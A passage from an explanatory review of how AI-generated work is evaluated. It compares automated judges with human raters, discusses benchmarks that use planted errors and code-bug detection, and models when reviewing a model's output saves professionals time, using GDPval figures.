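The choice of human raters matters too. Narayanan's largest judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the SummEval experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers on the same summaries.

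An automated judge may rank systems differently from people even when it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. In *METC* (2026), which compares tools for classifying grammar corrections, models agreed with professional annotators on 62% to 71% of labels, and the professionals agreed with each other on about 65%. The professionals placed the new tool slightly below an older one on English, but both automated judges placed it slightly above. The difference was within the margin of error, so neither ranking is certain.

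Errors in human labels can make a good automated judge look worse than it is. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person reexamined items on which automated judges disagreed with each other or with a benchmark's labels. The new verdicts increased the stronger judge's lead over the weaker one by 1.7 percentage points on one task and 3.3 on another.

Careful procedures can reduce these problems. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators wrote their own scoring guides and graded long business analyses before they saw any automated scores. This kept the automated judge's scores from influencing them, but the study still tested whether the judge agreed with people, not whether it could grade better than they did.

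### Tests with independent answers

To show that a judge is more accurate than people, researchers need answers that don't depend on those people's judgment. They can use an answer key, errors they planted, or problems discovered later.

On short tasks with known answers, models have often outperformed unaided people, as the AI did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. These results don't show what happens as tasks get longer.

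The DeepFact project planted errors among claims from long research reports. An AI agent judged the claims correctly more often than unaided specialists did, but most of the test claims were false, which would favor any judge that rejected too many.

*FLAWS* (2025) also used planted errors, to test whether five models could find them in scientific papers. Lù and colleagues similarly knew most of their answers in advance, because they had swapped the instructions themselves. They didn't have independent people judge the same runs, so their study can't show whether GPT-5.5's 80.9% is above or below human accuracy. Their review does suggest that the task is hard for people. Of the 850 recordings that were supposed to be successes, the team discarded 327 because it couldn't resolve reviewers' concerns.

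Yang and colleagues came closest to comparing people and AI on later outcomes. In their benchmark, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code went into the project, and the other half surfaced later. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the reviewers and the agent would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the agent beat people by 71.9% to 50%. The researchers chose equal numbers of both kinds of bug, which fixed the human score at 50%. If human reviewers catch a share h of all bugs in practice, the agent's share would be

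0.796h + 0.642(1 − h),

which is larger than h as long as h is below about 76%. So the agent would find more bugs than human reviewers unless they already caught at least three-quarters of them.

That estimate covers only bugs that somebody eventually found. It also doesn't count false alarms. The agent made about six comments per change, and the test checked only whether one of them named the known bug. The other comments may have been useful or may have wasted developers' time.

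None of these studies measures a crossover directly. To do so, a study would need to give people and automated judges the same work at several lengths, with errors known in advance, and record false alarms and costs for both. Each existing study lacks at least one of these parts.

### When checking costs more than it saves

The GDPval data allow an estimate of when a professional should stop checking a model's work and do the task alone. Suppose the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

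M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. This saves time only if

w > (M + R) / H.

Reviewing took 109 minutes on average, and doing the task by hand took 404. The model itself took only a few minutes, so it had to succeed at least 27% to 28% of the time to be worth trying.

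| Model | Success rate | Speed with one attempt | Speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Using GPT-4o would have made professionals slower than working alone, even though the model finished its part over 300 times as fast as they did. Repeated attempts would have slowed them further because they had to review each one. With one attempt, GPT-5 made them only 12% faster. More recent models should save more time if they succeed more often and their work takes no longer to check.

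These estimates count the model as successful only when its work was better than a professional's. That standard is strict, since experts most often described GPT-5's losing deliverables as acceptable but weaker. People might use many of those deliverables and save more time than estimated.

But the calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize bad work, so a reviewer who accepts everything after one minute would appear to save the most time. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

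Long tasks make it harder for a model to reach the threshold. Models in GDPval succeeded most often on tasks that took a professional under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. So if review always takes about a quarter as long as the work, a model could save time on short tasks and waste it on long ones. Careful checking can take a much larger share. At DeepFact's rate of 85 expert-hours per 200 claims, checking a report could take longer than writing it.
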